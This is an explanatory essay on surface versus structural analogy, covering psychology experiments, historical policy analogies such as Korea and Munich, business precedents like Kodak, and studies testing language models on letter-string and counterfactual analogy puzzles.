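# Do language model advisers reason from surface analogies in high-stakes advice?

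## What separates a surface analogy from a structural one

Analogical reasoning uses a familiar case, which psychologists call the source, to make sense of an unfamiliar one, the target. Students learn about the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and managers borrow pricing schemes from firms in other trades. The method is most appealing when there is little data, because a single comparison can suggest what is happening and what to do about it. It also goes wrong easily. According to *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study that gave people and language models the same business problems, Kodak's managers did well by running their film and camera business like Gillette's razors and blades. They then treated digital pictures as if they were film, and never recovered from the mistake.

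Two cases have surface similarity when their names, objects, setting or wording are alike. They have structural similarity when their parts relate to one another in similar ways, especially in what causes what. The difference matters more now that people bring decisions about illness, investments and foreign policy to language models. A model trained on much of the written record will rarely lack a precedent to offer, and one that shares only vocabulary with the case at hand can do more harm than having no precedent.

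A language model learns by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of this training aims at analogy in particular, so whatever skill a model has with analogies is a by-product. It is therefore unclear what the model has learned. Articles on razor-and-blade pricing, for example, contain both the typical words of the subject and the logic of the business, and both help predict the next word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The extra steps give it room to check a comparison, but also to build a longer case for a bad one.

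### Relations before objects

Gentner (1983) argues in *Structure-Mapping* that a count of shared features cannot explain analogy, using the comparison of a battery to a reservoir as an example. People accept the comparison even though the two differ in size, shape and colour, and it would be no stronger if both were cylindrical. It works because both store energy and release it to drive something else.

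Gentner's structure-mapping theory divides what a person knows about a case into attributes, relations and higher-order relations. An attribute describes one object, such as the sun being yellow. A relation links two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation links other relations, as when the sun's pull on the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around it. To interpret "the atom is like the solar system", a listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops attributes such as the sun's color, and carries the relations across.

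Not every relation transfers, though. "The sun is heavier than the planet" and "the sun is hotter than the planet" have the same grammatical form, but only the first transfers to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass is connected to distance, attraction and orbit, so if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature could change without affecting any of these. At the other extreme is what she calls "mere appearance", where objects look alike but no relations carry over. For example, a sunflower looks like the sun, but we can't infer anything about its behaviour from the resemblance.

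The theory has a gap that matters for advice. Musker and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism that it assumes a description already divided into objects and relations, when much of the difficulty is working out which relations are relevant. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) instead defines a feature as structural if it plays a causal part in reaching the goal, and as surface otherwise. The two definitions agree on most examples, but the causal one is easier to apply because one can ask whether any given difference between two cases would change the outcome.

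### A drone maker looks for a precedent

Using an analogy involves recalling a past case (retrieval), lining up its parts with those of the new case (mapping) and, if there are several candidates, choosing the best (matching). *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* illustrates these steps with a midsized manufacturer that has always sold its drones outright. It is considering charging clients for each hour of flight while keeping and maintaining the drones itself.

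The razor-and-blade model is probably the first precedent that comes to mind, because it is famous and also combines a durable object with repeat payments. But a razor company makes its money on blades and gains a sale when one goes dull, whereas the drone maker pays for its own spare parts. When a rotor wears out, the drone maker has to pay for the repair and earns nothing from the drone while it is in the workshop.

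A less obvious precedent comes from jet engines. Rolls-Royce pioneered a scheme called "power by the hour", in which the manufacturer keeps ownership of the engine, is paid according to how much it is used, and carries operating risks that used to fall on the customer. Engines and small drones have little in common as products or in who buys them, but the same causes operate in both cases.

| | Razor and blade | Drones by the flight hour | Power by the hour |
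|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the equipment | Customer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Source of profit | Sale of consumables | Hours flown | Hours of engine use |
| What rapid wear means for the manufacturer | More sales | Repair costs and lost hours | Repair costs and lost hours |

The choice of precedent changes the advice. Someone reasoning from razors would price the drones low and seek a profit on parts. Someone reasoning from engines would build durable drones, spend money on spotting faults early and set the hourly price high enough to cover breakdowns. Even the better match leaves a causal difference to check, because Rolls-Royce may be able to absorb risks that would bankrupt a midsized firm.

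The same study formalizes the idea. It represents each case as a network, with concepts as points and causal links as arrows. *T* is the true network of the target, *t* is the decision maker's current sketch of it, and *s* is their sketch of a past case. The past case is worth using if *s* is closer to *T* than both *t* and a random network are. Surface similarity is overlap in the points, and structural similarity is overlap in the pattern of arrows. Nobody can inspect *T*, so the drone maker has to judge the Rolls-Royce precedent against its own sketch of the drone business. If that sketch leaves out who pays for repairs, the comparison with razors will seem sound.

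### What people do

The classic evidence on human analogy comes from a medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave some students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads let small groups pass but explode under a large force, so he splits his army and sends each group down a different road to arrive at the same time. Of the students who read the story and were told it might help, 76% proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of those who read no story.

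Students' success depended heavily on the hint. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what they were told was a memory test, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the story. The groups were very small, but the gap was large, and the students without a hint remembered the story just as well as the others. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

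A source that looks more like the target comes to mind more readily. Holyoak and Koh tested students who had covered the tumour problem in their psychology textbook some days earlier. The students had to work out how to mend a broken filament inside a sealed light bulb with a laser, when a beam strong enough to mend it would shatter the glass. Without a hint, 81% proposed converging lasers, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks. Holyoak and Koh attributed much of the difference from the earlier results to lasers being more like X-rays than armies are.

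People who are poor at retrieving analogies may still be good at judging them. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) separated the two abilities. Thirty students read a set of stories, including one about a hawk named Karla. A hunter shoots at Karla with featherless arrows and misses, she offers him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he gives up shooting hawks. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Some new stories kept similar characters but changed how the events caused one another. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers to win his goodwill, and he later kills her with a bolt fitted with them. Other stories kept the causal structure but replaced the characters. In one of these, a small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells the attacker its computers and receives a promise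 of peace.

Students recalled the original story 78% of the time when the new one had familiar characters and 44% of the time when it had the familiar plot. Yet when they rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other, the stories with the familiar plot (the true analogies) averaged 4.40 out of 5, and those with familiar characters (the look-alikes) only 2.80. The instructions had warned students about superficial resemblances, which may have widened the gap, but Gentner and colleagues dropped the warning in a later experiment and still found that the ratings followed shared relations.

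Some psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is too unlike ordinary remembering, and people do produce many more analogies when they have a point to argue. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino that addressed this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant had to make a persuasive case about a new situation that paralleled a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on it, compared with 30% when it did not. Gentner finds this less discouraging than it might seem, because things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike, so a surface match is often a useful one too, and because experts get better at retrieving cases by structure within their own field.

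### Two tests for an adviser

Nobody can tell from a single piece of advice whether it came from a surface analogy or a structural one, because the razor comparison and the engine comparison both come with a fluent explanation. But an observer can change the case and see whether the answer changes.

Holyoak and Koh's distinction suggests two ways to alter a case when testing an adviser. A surface-change test alters the names, objects or wording but keeps the causal structure, so a good adviser gives the same answer. Swapping the fortress for a tumour, for example, leaves the causes of success in place, so the same plan should still work. In a structure-change test, the case looks the same but something decisive is different, so a good adviser changes its answer to suit. For example, if the hospital owns only one ray machine, the patient, tumour and doctor are unchanged, but several rays can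 no longer arrive at once and the familiar plan fails.

For the drone maker, a surface change might replace the drones with tractors that farmers hire by the hour on the same terms, and the advice should still follow the engine precedent. A structural change would keep the drones, the clients and the talk of flight hours, but clients would buy the drones cheaply and pay a large markup on parts that wear out with each hour flown. Razors would then be a better precedent than engines.

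Researchers have a stricter form of each test for language models. A counterfactual variant keeps the rule of a familiar problem but applies it to unfamiliar materials, such as a reordered alphabet, so that recall does not help. A trap case resembles a familiar problem but changes a decisive detail, so that the familiar answer is wrong.

A model can easily pass surface-change tests and fail structure-change tests, or the reverse. An adviser that always recommends converging forces will answer correctly after any surface change to the tumour puzzle, but fail when the hospital has only one machine. A less crude adviser recognises the type of problem however it is presented, then gives the stock solution without checking that its conditions hold. Conversely, a model might notice the single machine because the rest of the puzzle is familiar, yet fail when the same puzzle is written in invented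 symbols. An adviser whose answers change with every rewording will also seem sensitive to structure, so a structure-change test has to check that the new answer is right as well as different.

This is also why neither result alone settles whether a model "genuinely" reasons by analogy. A right answer may come from memory if the altered puzzle was in the training text. A wrong answer may have little to do with analogy, since Musker and colleagues raise the possibility that models fail some unfamiliar problems because of incidental demands of the task. For example, a model could find the rule but miscount the letters. Even equal scores don't establish that models and people reason the same way. In the same researchers' experiments, the best models of the time matched people in several conditions, but the order of the examples and the presence of an irrelevant one disrupted the models more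 than people. Musker and colleagues concluded that models and people probably reach their answers by different means. For someone deciding whether to take a model's advice, the mechanism matters less than whether its answers change when, and only when, they should, across many cases of the kind they care about.

### One case and many

A well-matched analogy is still a single case. The Rolls-Royce precedent helps to explain how charging by the hour can work, but not how often it does. To estimate that, the drone maker needs a reference class, the whole set of comparable past cases, which here might be every equipment manufacturer that moved from selling its machines to charging for their use. The share that succeeded is the base rate. If 30 of 100 such firms had made money, the sensible starting estimate would be 30%, which the company could then raise or lower for its own circumstances.

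Choosing a reference class raises the same difficulty as choosing an analogy. "All drone companies" groups cases by their objects, while "all manufacturers that kept ownership and charged for use" groups them by what drives the result, and the two classes may have very different base rates. The economist Philippe Jehiel has modelled people as sorting situations into "analogy classes" and forming one expectation for each class, and there too the hard part is picking the relevant class. A reference class does at least require counting the failures. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* warns that stories of successful business analogies may be just the visible survivors, and a firm that copied Rolls-Royce and went out of business is unlikely to be remembered as a precedent.

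## How officials and investors have used historical comparisons

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) recounts how President Harry Truman urged Congress in July 1950 to send troops to South Korea, arguing that the 1930s had shown that appeasing an aggressor leads to war. Fifteen years later, officials deciding what to do in Vietnam compared the situation to Korea. The Obama administration compared Afghanistan to Vietnam in its own debates, according to *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021).

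Officials left many written records of these comparisons, and psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on them. The records and experiments provide a human standard, though not a very high one, for judging a model adviser.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. He argues that analogies help decision makers with six tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding possible responses, estimating how likely each is to succeed, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers.

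Three past cases dominated the debate. In Korea, American-led forces had driven back a communist invasion, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces captured a French garrison, and France gave up its war in Indochina. Someone who accepted one of these precedents could use it to answer most of the questions on Khong's list.

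| | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | A communist state is attacking its neighbour | An aggressor is testing the democracies | A Western army is fighting a nationalist movement |
| The stakes | The spread of communism in Asia | A much larger war later | Lives and prestige lost in a hopeless war |
| The response | Fight, but don't provoke China | Stand firm | Find a way out |

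Khong gives the Korean War analogy a special role because it can explain how the United States intervened in Vietnam as well as why it did. The Munich analogy supported using force but gave little guidance on how much. The Korean analogy implied that force would work but that too much of it would bring in China, which fits President Lyndon Johnson's choice to escalate step by step.

The wars in Korea and Vietnam looked alike but had different causes. Both were Asian countries divided into a communist north and an anti-communist south, and the United States backed the south in each. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. This difference matters because an army can push an invader back across a border, but it can't do that to guerrillas who recruit in the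 villages it is defending.

Johnson's advisers had heard this objection from George Ball, the under secretary of state, who wrote a long memo against deeper involvement in October 1964 that listed differences from Korea. South Vietnam lacked the stable government and the population willing to fight that South Korea had had. The Korean War began with a massed invasion, while in Vietnam there was only slow infiltration. Ball thought the French defeat was the better guide, but he lost the argument.

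Khong argues that policymakers make such choices because they pick analogies by "superficial similarities", as Hornstein quotes him, and favour cases that come to mind easily. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, for example, had been the State Department official responsible for the Far East when the Korean War broke out. Khong's account is close to what laboratory studies of retrieval would predict. Korea's continued influence after Ball had set out the differences is more worrying, because the students in Gentner and colleagues' experiments were good at judging analogies once they had both stories in front of them. However, the students, unlike the officials, had no stake in the answer.

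### Reasons or excuses?

Some scholars doubt that the analogies mattered much. They think leaders decide for other reasons and then look through history for a case that supports the decision. Johnson feared that losing Vietnam would damage him politically and that a large war would ruin his domestic programme, so gradual escalation suited him regardless of what had happened in Korea.

Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in private, where there was no public to win over, and that the analogies explain why they chose one particular option. The first point is weaker than it looks, because officials also have to persuade each other and the president. The second is better evidence, since a leader who only wanted an excuse for war could have cited Munich alone. Still, domestic politics and the memory of Korea both gave officials reason to choose the same middle course, and it is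 hard to see how documents alone could show which was decisive.

Analogies seem to help leaders win support for a policy. *Another Munich crisis* (2025), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, reports that they can shift opinion in favour of a foreign policy action by "about 7 percent". The figure appears to come from *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), which describes three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. In one scenario, set in 2030, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants read only that, while others also read the president's argument that giving way to Hitler at Munich had led to further conquests. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and mass killings in Myanmar with the Bosnian War.

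Across the three experiments, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points compared with no justification at all, which is a weak baseline. In the third experiment, Blair and colleagues compared the Munich analogy with citing experts from the Defense and State Departments and found no detectable difference. An analogy did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that analogies and appeals to experts work through similar mechanisms.

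Analogies had their largest effect on how people saw the president. They raised positive views of qualities such as competence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, about twice their effect on views of the strategy. Citing a precedent can therefore improve people's opinion of an adviser much more than their opinion of the advice. The experiments did not directly compare apt analogies with poor ones, so they can't show how far a bad fit would reduce the benefit. Relevance may matter, since analogies to the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War had no significant effect when a president used them to reject regime change in Iran but was actually proposing a limited strike.

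Real speeches have been less persuasive. In *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) tested excerpts from speeches that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave to foreign audiences after Russia's 2022 invasion. Each excerpt drew on the audience's own history, such as Pearl Harbor for Americans and the Second World War for the British. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries tested, but increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel. The seven-point effect is therefore best read as a result for invented crises and one American public.

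### A crisis with misleading details

Documents and opinion surveys do not show whether a resemblance irrelevant to the problem can change someone's advice. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) tested this with 42 political science undergraduates. The students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do.

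The versions differed in their incidental details. In one, the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and refugees fled in railway boxcars. In another, the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, and refugees fled in small boats. These details did not change the military or political problem, but students who read the version that recalled the Second World War recommended a more forceful response. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war, so they may not have noticed that the details were influencing them.

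In two other studies, Gilovich found a similar effect among people making judgments in their own field. The participants, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, rated descriptions of invented players higher when they included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

The crisis experiment is a surface-change test like those described in the previous section, but with people as the advisers. Its results are tentative because it divided only 42 students among several versions, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication in the four decades since.

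Ghilani and colleagues come closest, although they varied the lesson people drew from the past rather than the incidental details. In their first two studies, participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich had. Then, in what they were told was a separate study, they read an invented news article about negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, which described American policy as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the lesson to Iran, those who had read about Munich should have expected a conciliatory policy to turn out badly, and those who had read about Versailles should have expected the same of an uncompromising one.

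Neither study found this pattern overall, though it appeared weakly among participants who knew less about current affairs. A third study used the 1998 American air strikes against al-Qaeda. Participants told that the strikes had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001 were reportedly more pessimistic about Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State than those told that the strikes had prevented something worse. That result is hard to rely on, because the paper's table of unadjusted averages shows the opposite order. A fourth study, on Kosovo and Catalonia, found no effect.

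Across all 1,282 participants, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the less informed it was 0.24, which is still small. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject can rely on their own views and have less need of an analogy. If so, the people most easily misled by a precedent are those with the most reason to ask for advice. But Rusk and his colleagues were well informed, and Ghilani and colleagues acknowledge that experts may rely on analogies too.

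### Listing likenesses and differences

The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers go wrong because they seize on the first comparison that comes to mind and never test whether it applies. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy simple enough for busy officials, which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains. Before discussing what to do, officials write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Whenever someone proposes an analogy, they list how it resembles the present and how it differs. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who could not find at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the analogy further.

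Neustadt and May also advised officials to trace the history of an issue on a timeline and put odds on the outcomes they expect. They recommended asking "Alexander's question", which is what new evidence would change an official's mind. For example, an official who saw the Vietnam War as similar to the Korean War might change their mind if evidence showed that most of the guerrillas came from South Vietnam.

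The book's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Donato, they used few analogies and examined those they used. They dropped comparisons with the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful. They kept the comparison between a surprise American air strike and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to strike at once. That comparison was a moral one and did not depend on any other similarity between Cuba and Hawaii.

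This is weak evidence for the method, however. Kennedy's group met more than twenty years before Neustadt and May wrote the method down, and a group that careful might have done well with any procedure. NASA's history programme turned the same steps into a checklist, which shows that people find them usable, but nobody appears to have run a controlled trial comparing decisions made with and without the lists.

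In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo on whether France's position in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy for America's in 1965. He listed differences, including France's colonial aims and its political divisions at home, and concluded that the United States was in a much stronger position. Bundy dismissed the French analogy with the same method Ball had used to attack the Korean one. Listing differences slows people down, but it doesn't show them which differences would change the outcome.

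A better list would explain how each item affects the comparison. "France was a colonial power" matters if villagers supported the guerrillas because they wanted foreigners out, but in that case they might see Americans the same way. The Strategist makes a similar point about comparing Ukraine with Czechoslovakia in 1938. Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did not, so anyone who uses Munich to argue for firmness is claiming that this difference is unimportant, which may be right but is a claim they should have to defend.

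### Kodak and Blockbuster

Managers use analogies in much the same conditions as officials do. *Walking between decision models*, a study of strategic decisions, found that managers use them when cause and effect are unclear, and switch to other methods once an analogy has given them a theory of the problem. But when cause and effect are unclear, it is also hardest to tell that a resemblance is only superficial, because a manager who doesn't yet know what drives the new case has little to check the old one against.

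A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and in 2005 the company led digital camera sales in the United States. Yet Kodak and Blockbuster are often cited as precedents for any firm facing a new technology, usually as companies that ignored the future until it was too late. Kodak's problem was that its profits had come from film, which digital cameras don't use. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales and survived, partly by using its expertise in chemistry to make other products, such as films for flat screens.

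Blockbuster, a video rental chain with thousands of shops, is famous for turning down a chance to buy Netflix in 2000. Netflix was then losing money and sent DVDs to customers by post. It did not begin streaming until 2007. Blockbuster started its own DVD-by-post service in 2004 and expanded it quickly, but it had heavy debts. In 2007 new management shifted the focus back to its shops, and the company went bankrupt in 2010.

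So the two companies are more alike in how they ended and the lesson people draw from them than in why they failed. Adopting the new technology sooner would have done little for Kodak unless it also found a new source of profit. The advice makes more sense for Blockbuster, which had a competing service and then pulled back from it. A board that hears it is "the next Kodak" should ask whether the new product can earn what the old one did, and what happened to other firms in the same position. One of those firms, Fujifilm, is rarely mentioned in the warning because it is still in business.

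### AI shares and the dot-com boom

In 2025 and 2026, investors have often compared AI companies to the internet companies of the late 1990s. The Nasdaq index, which contains many American technology shares, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. Investors who cite this precedent usually mean that AI shares will crash too.

Some similarities between the dot-com and AI booms are of little use to an investor. Both had a new technology, grand predictions and companies rushing to add the technology's name to their own, but these features would be present whether or not the shares were worth their price. Valuation is more informative, because a high price has further to fall if profits disappoint. By late 2025, American shares were more expensive relative to their average earnings over the previous ten years than at any time since the dot-com boom.

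The financing of the earlier boom explains much of the damage that followed. Telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic they expected soon. Most of the cable was still unused when the crash came, and many of the companies could not repay their debts. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers the money to buy their products, so they lost both the sales and the loans.

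Parts of this pattern have reappeared. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, whose data centres would run on Nvidia's chips. Like Lucent, Nvidia would be helping to fund demand for its own product, though through an investment rather than a loan. The biggest builders of data centres, including Microsoft and Alphabet, had profitable older businesses to pay for them, which most of the cable companies lacked, but by late 2025 several of the builders were also borrowing heavily.

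Demand is a clearer difference. Cloud companies in 2025 were short of computing capacity, whereas the cable companies had far more than they could sell. But AI investment is riskier in another respect, because AI chips lose much of their value within several years, while fibre laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades. Chip owners therefore have less time to wait for customers if demand falls short.

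Today's leading companies make real profits, and people often cite this against the dot-com comparison. Profits distinguish these companies from the many internet start-ups of 2000 that had none, but not from Cisco, a profitable maker of networking equipment whose shares still lost more than four fifths of their value.

The internet changed commerce about as much as its promoters had predicted, yet someone who bought the Nasdaq index at its peak in 2000 waited around 15 years to get their money back. Evidence that AI is useful therefore doesn't show that shares in AI companies are a good buy, and a fall in those shares wouldn't show that the technology had failed.

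Even a careful comparison with 2000 draws on only one boom. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies that are mostly not listed on a stock exchange. Forming a reference class of similar investments worked better than relying on a few familiar ones. In a second study, of film revenues, they combined a reference class with judgements of how similar each past film was to the new one. This produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate revenue from a film's measurable features.

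For AI shares, the reference class might be past investment booms in new infrastructure, including railways, electricity and the internet. An investor could give more weight to booms with similar debts and demand. The class would also have to include booms that faded without a crash, which are harder to find because few people wrote books about them.

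## Tests with reordered alphabets and unfamiliar symbols

Munich, Kodak and the dot-com crash are poor test cases for a language model because its training data includes many discussions of each. When the model makes an apt comparison, nobody can tell whether it worked out the likeness or recalled it from someone else's essay. Researchers therefore use puzzles with almost no content, where only a rule carries over from one case to the other, and then test the model on counterfactual variants of these puzzles.

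Tests with reordered alphabets and unfamiliar symbols change almost nothing but the surface of a problem. They have also been central to a four-year dispute about whether language models reason by analogy or repeat what they have read.

### GPT-3 against the students

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study analogy with as little background knowledge as possible. A typical problem asks: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. One way to get there takes four steps:

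1. Line up the two strings in the example. The first three letters stay the same and the last one changes.
2. Work out how the old last letter relates to the new one. In the alphabet, e comes right after d.
3. Line up the new string with the old one. The letter l is in the position that d had.
4. Apply the same relation. The letter right after l is m, so the answer is i j k m.

Someone who copied the surface of the example would answer i j k e, because e appeared there. The usual answer keeps the relation "comes right after" but not the particular letters, as a good analogy should according to Gentner's theory.

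Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogy problems to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the previous one, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter and sorting. Many problems added a complication, such as a reversed string or a switch from letters to words. In one problem that switched to words, p q r changed to p q s, so "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot".

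GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds. It also tended to do worse on the problems that students found hard, with a correlation of 0.7 across problem types.

GPT-3 also did well on digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues invented so that the problems could not already be on the internet. Each is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty, and the solver has to find the rule that fills it. In the simplest kind, a row might read 5 5 5 and the next 6 6 and a blank. In others, the numbers rise by a fixed amount, or each row contains the same three digits in a different order. The odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times as high for GPT-3 as for 40 students, although the best student got everything right. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the main matrix effects with a different model,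 Mixtral-8x7B.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had picked up a broad ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. If so, its scores should not drop much when the problems use less familiar material.

### Shuffling the alphabet

The method for checking this comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that models did well on, including arithmetic, programming and chess, and changed an assumption that people normally leave unstated. One task asked for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. Adding and carrying work as usual, but 15 plus 14 makes 30. A model that has learned how to add should still get these sums right, unlike one that has mostly memorised base-10 sums.

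GPT-4 and three other models consistently did worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. They did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues inferred that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. They described reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

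Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. Before blaming a model's reasoning for an error, the tester asks a very simple question, such as which number follows 8 in base 9, to confirm that the model understands the new conditions. They acknowledged that an altered task may still be harder in itself, and this became the main dispute over letter strings.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to Webb and colleagues' puzzles. They told GPT-3 to use an alphabet with all 26 letters in random order. Its first eight letters were x y l k w b f z, and the next seven were t n j r q a h. The earlier problem can be rewritten in this alphabet as "If x y l k changes to x y l w, what should t n j r change to?"

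The four steps are the same as before. Only the last letter changes, from k to w, which comes right after k in the invented alphabet. The letter in the matching position is r, which is followed by q, so the answer is t n j q. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s.

| | Normal alphabet | Invented alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
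| Problem | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |
| Harder example, moving two places | a b c d → a b c f | x y l k → x y l b |
| Answer to the same problem | i j k n | t n j a |

On the harder version in the invented alphabet, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did well only at sorting and at removing a repeated letter, where the answer uses letters already in the question. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet.

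Hodel and West thought the training data was the explanation. When they asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, it produced some, which suggests that its training data included such problems. They admitted that this evidence was circumstantial, since ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3. They also objected to using human scores as the test of whether a model can reason. They pointed out that adults would beat children at these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason.

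Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They used seven different alphabets for each number of moved letters, and also made up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all these alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People's scores hardly varied with the alphabet, while the models' scores fell, especially with symbols.

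The contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those where the new string was also reversed or had its letters doubled. People averaged only 36% on these, and the models scored not much lower. So the claim that people carry rules over easily holds for short, simple rules, but many people also fail with longer ones.

### Moving a blank

Lewis and Mitchell made two variants of the digit matrices. In one, they replaced the digits with symbols. In the other, they kept the digits but put the blank in a random cell instead of always at the bottom right.

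| Share correct | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

Replacing every digit with a symbol made almost no difference, while moving the blank lowered both models' scores by more than 30 percentage points. The small effect of symbols seems odd, because in the letter-string tests they lowered scores the most. One reason may be that Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out matrices with rising or falling numbers, since symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules depend only on which items are the same and which are different, so a model could follow them without learning a new sequence.

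The effect of moving the blank needs another explanation. When the blank comes last, completing the matrix means continuing a text, which language models are trained to do. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to infer the rule from cells on both sides and then go back to fill the blank. GPT-4 could parse the layout, since it correctly identified the blank's position in all nine trials.

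The unfamiliar symbols looked like the more drastic change but did not hurt the models' performance, while the milder-looking change did. A test using only the symbols would therefore have made these models look robust. Similarly, an adviser's answers might stay the same when the country and industry change but depend on whether the user puts the precedent before or after the new case.

### Was it only counting?

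Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffling the alphabet also tests counting, because a solver has to find two letters' positions in the unfamiliar order to see how they relate. Language models of the time were known to be bad at counting, so the poor scores might reflect that weakness rather than an inability to reason by analogy.

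They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. It often used code to look up each letter's position, without being told to. For the problem above, such a program would turn x y l k into 1 2 3 4 and x y l w into 1 2 3 5, so the last number goes up by one. The string t n j r is 9 10 11 12, so the answer is 9 10 11 13, which is t n j q.

Webb and colleagues compared the results with those of 99 people on one-place problems and 97 others on two-place problems. GPT-4 with code did about as well as the people (P = 0.496, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the two were equally good). The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), reports P = 0.92, which leads to the same conclusion. Without code, GPT-4 got only about 22% right.

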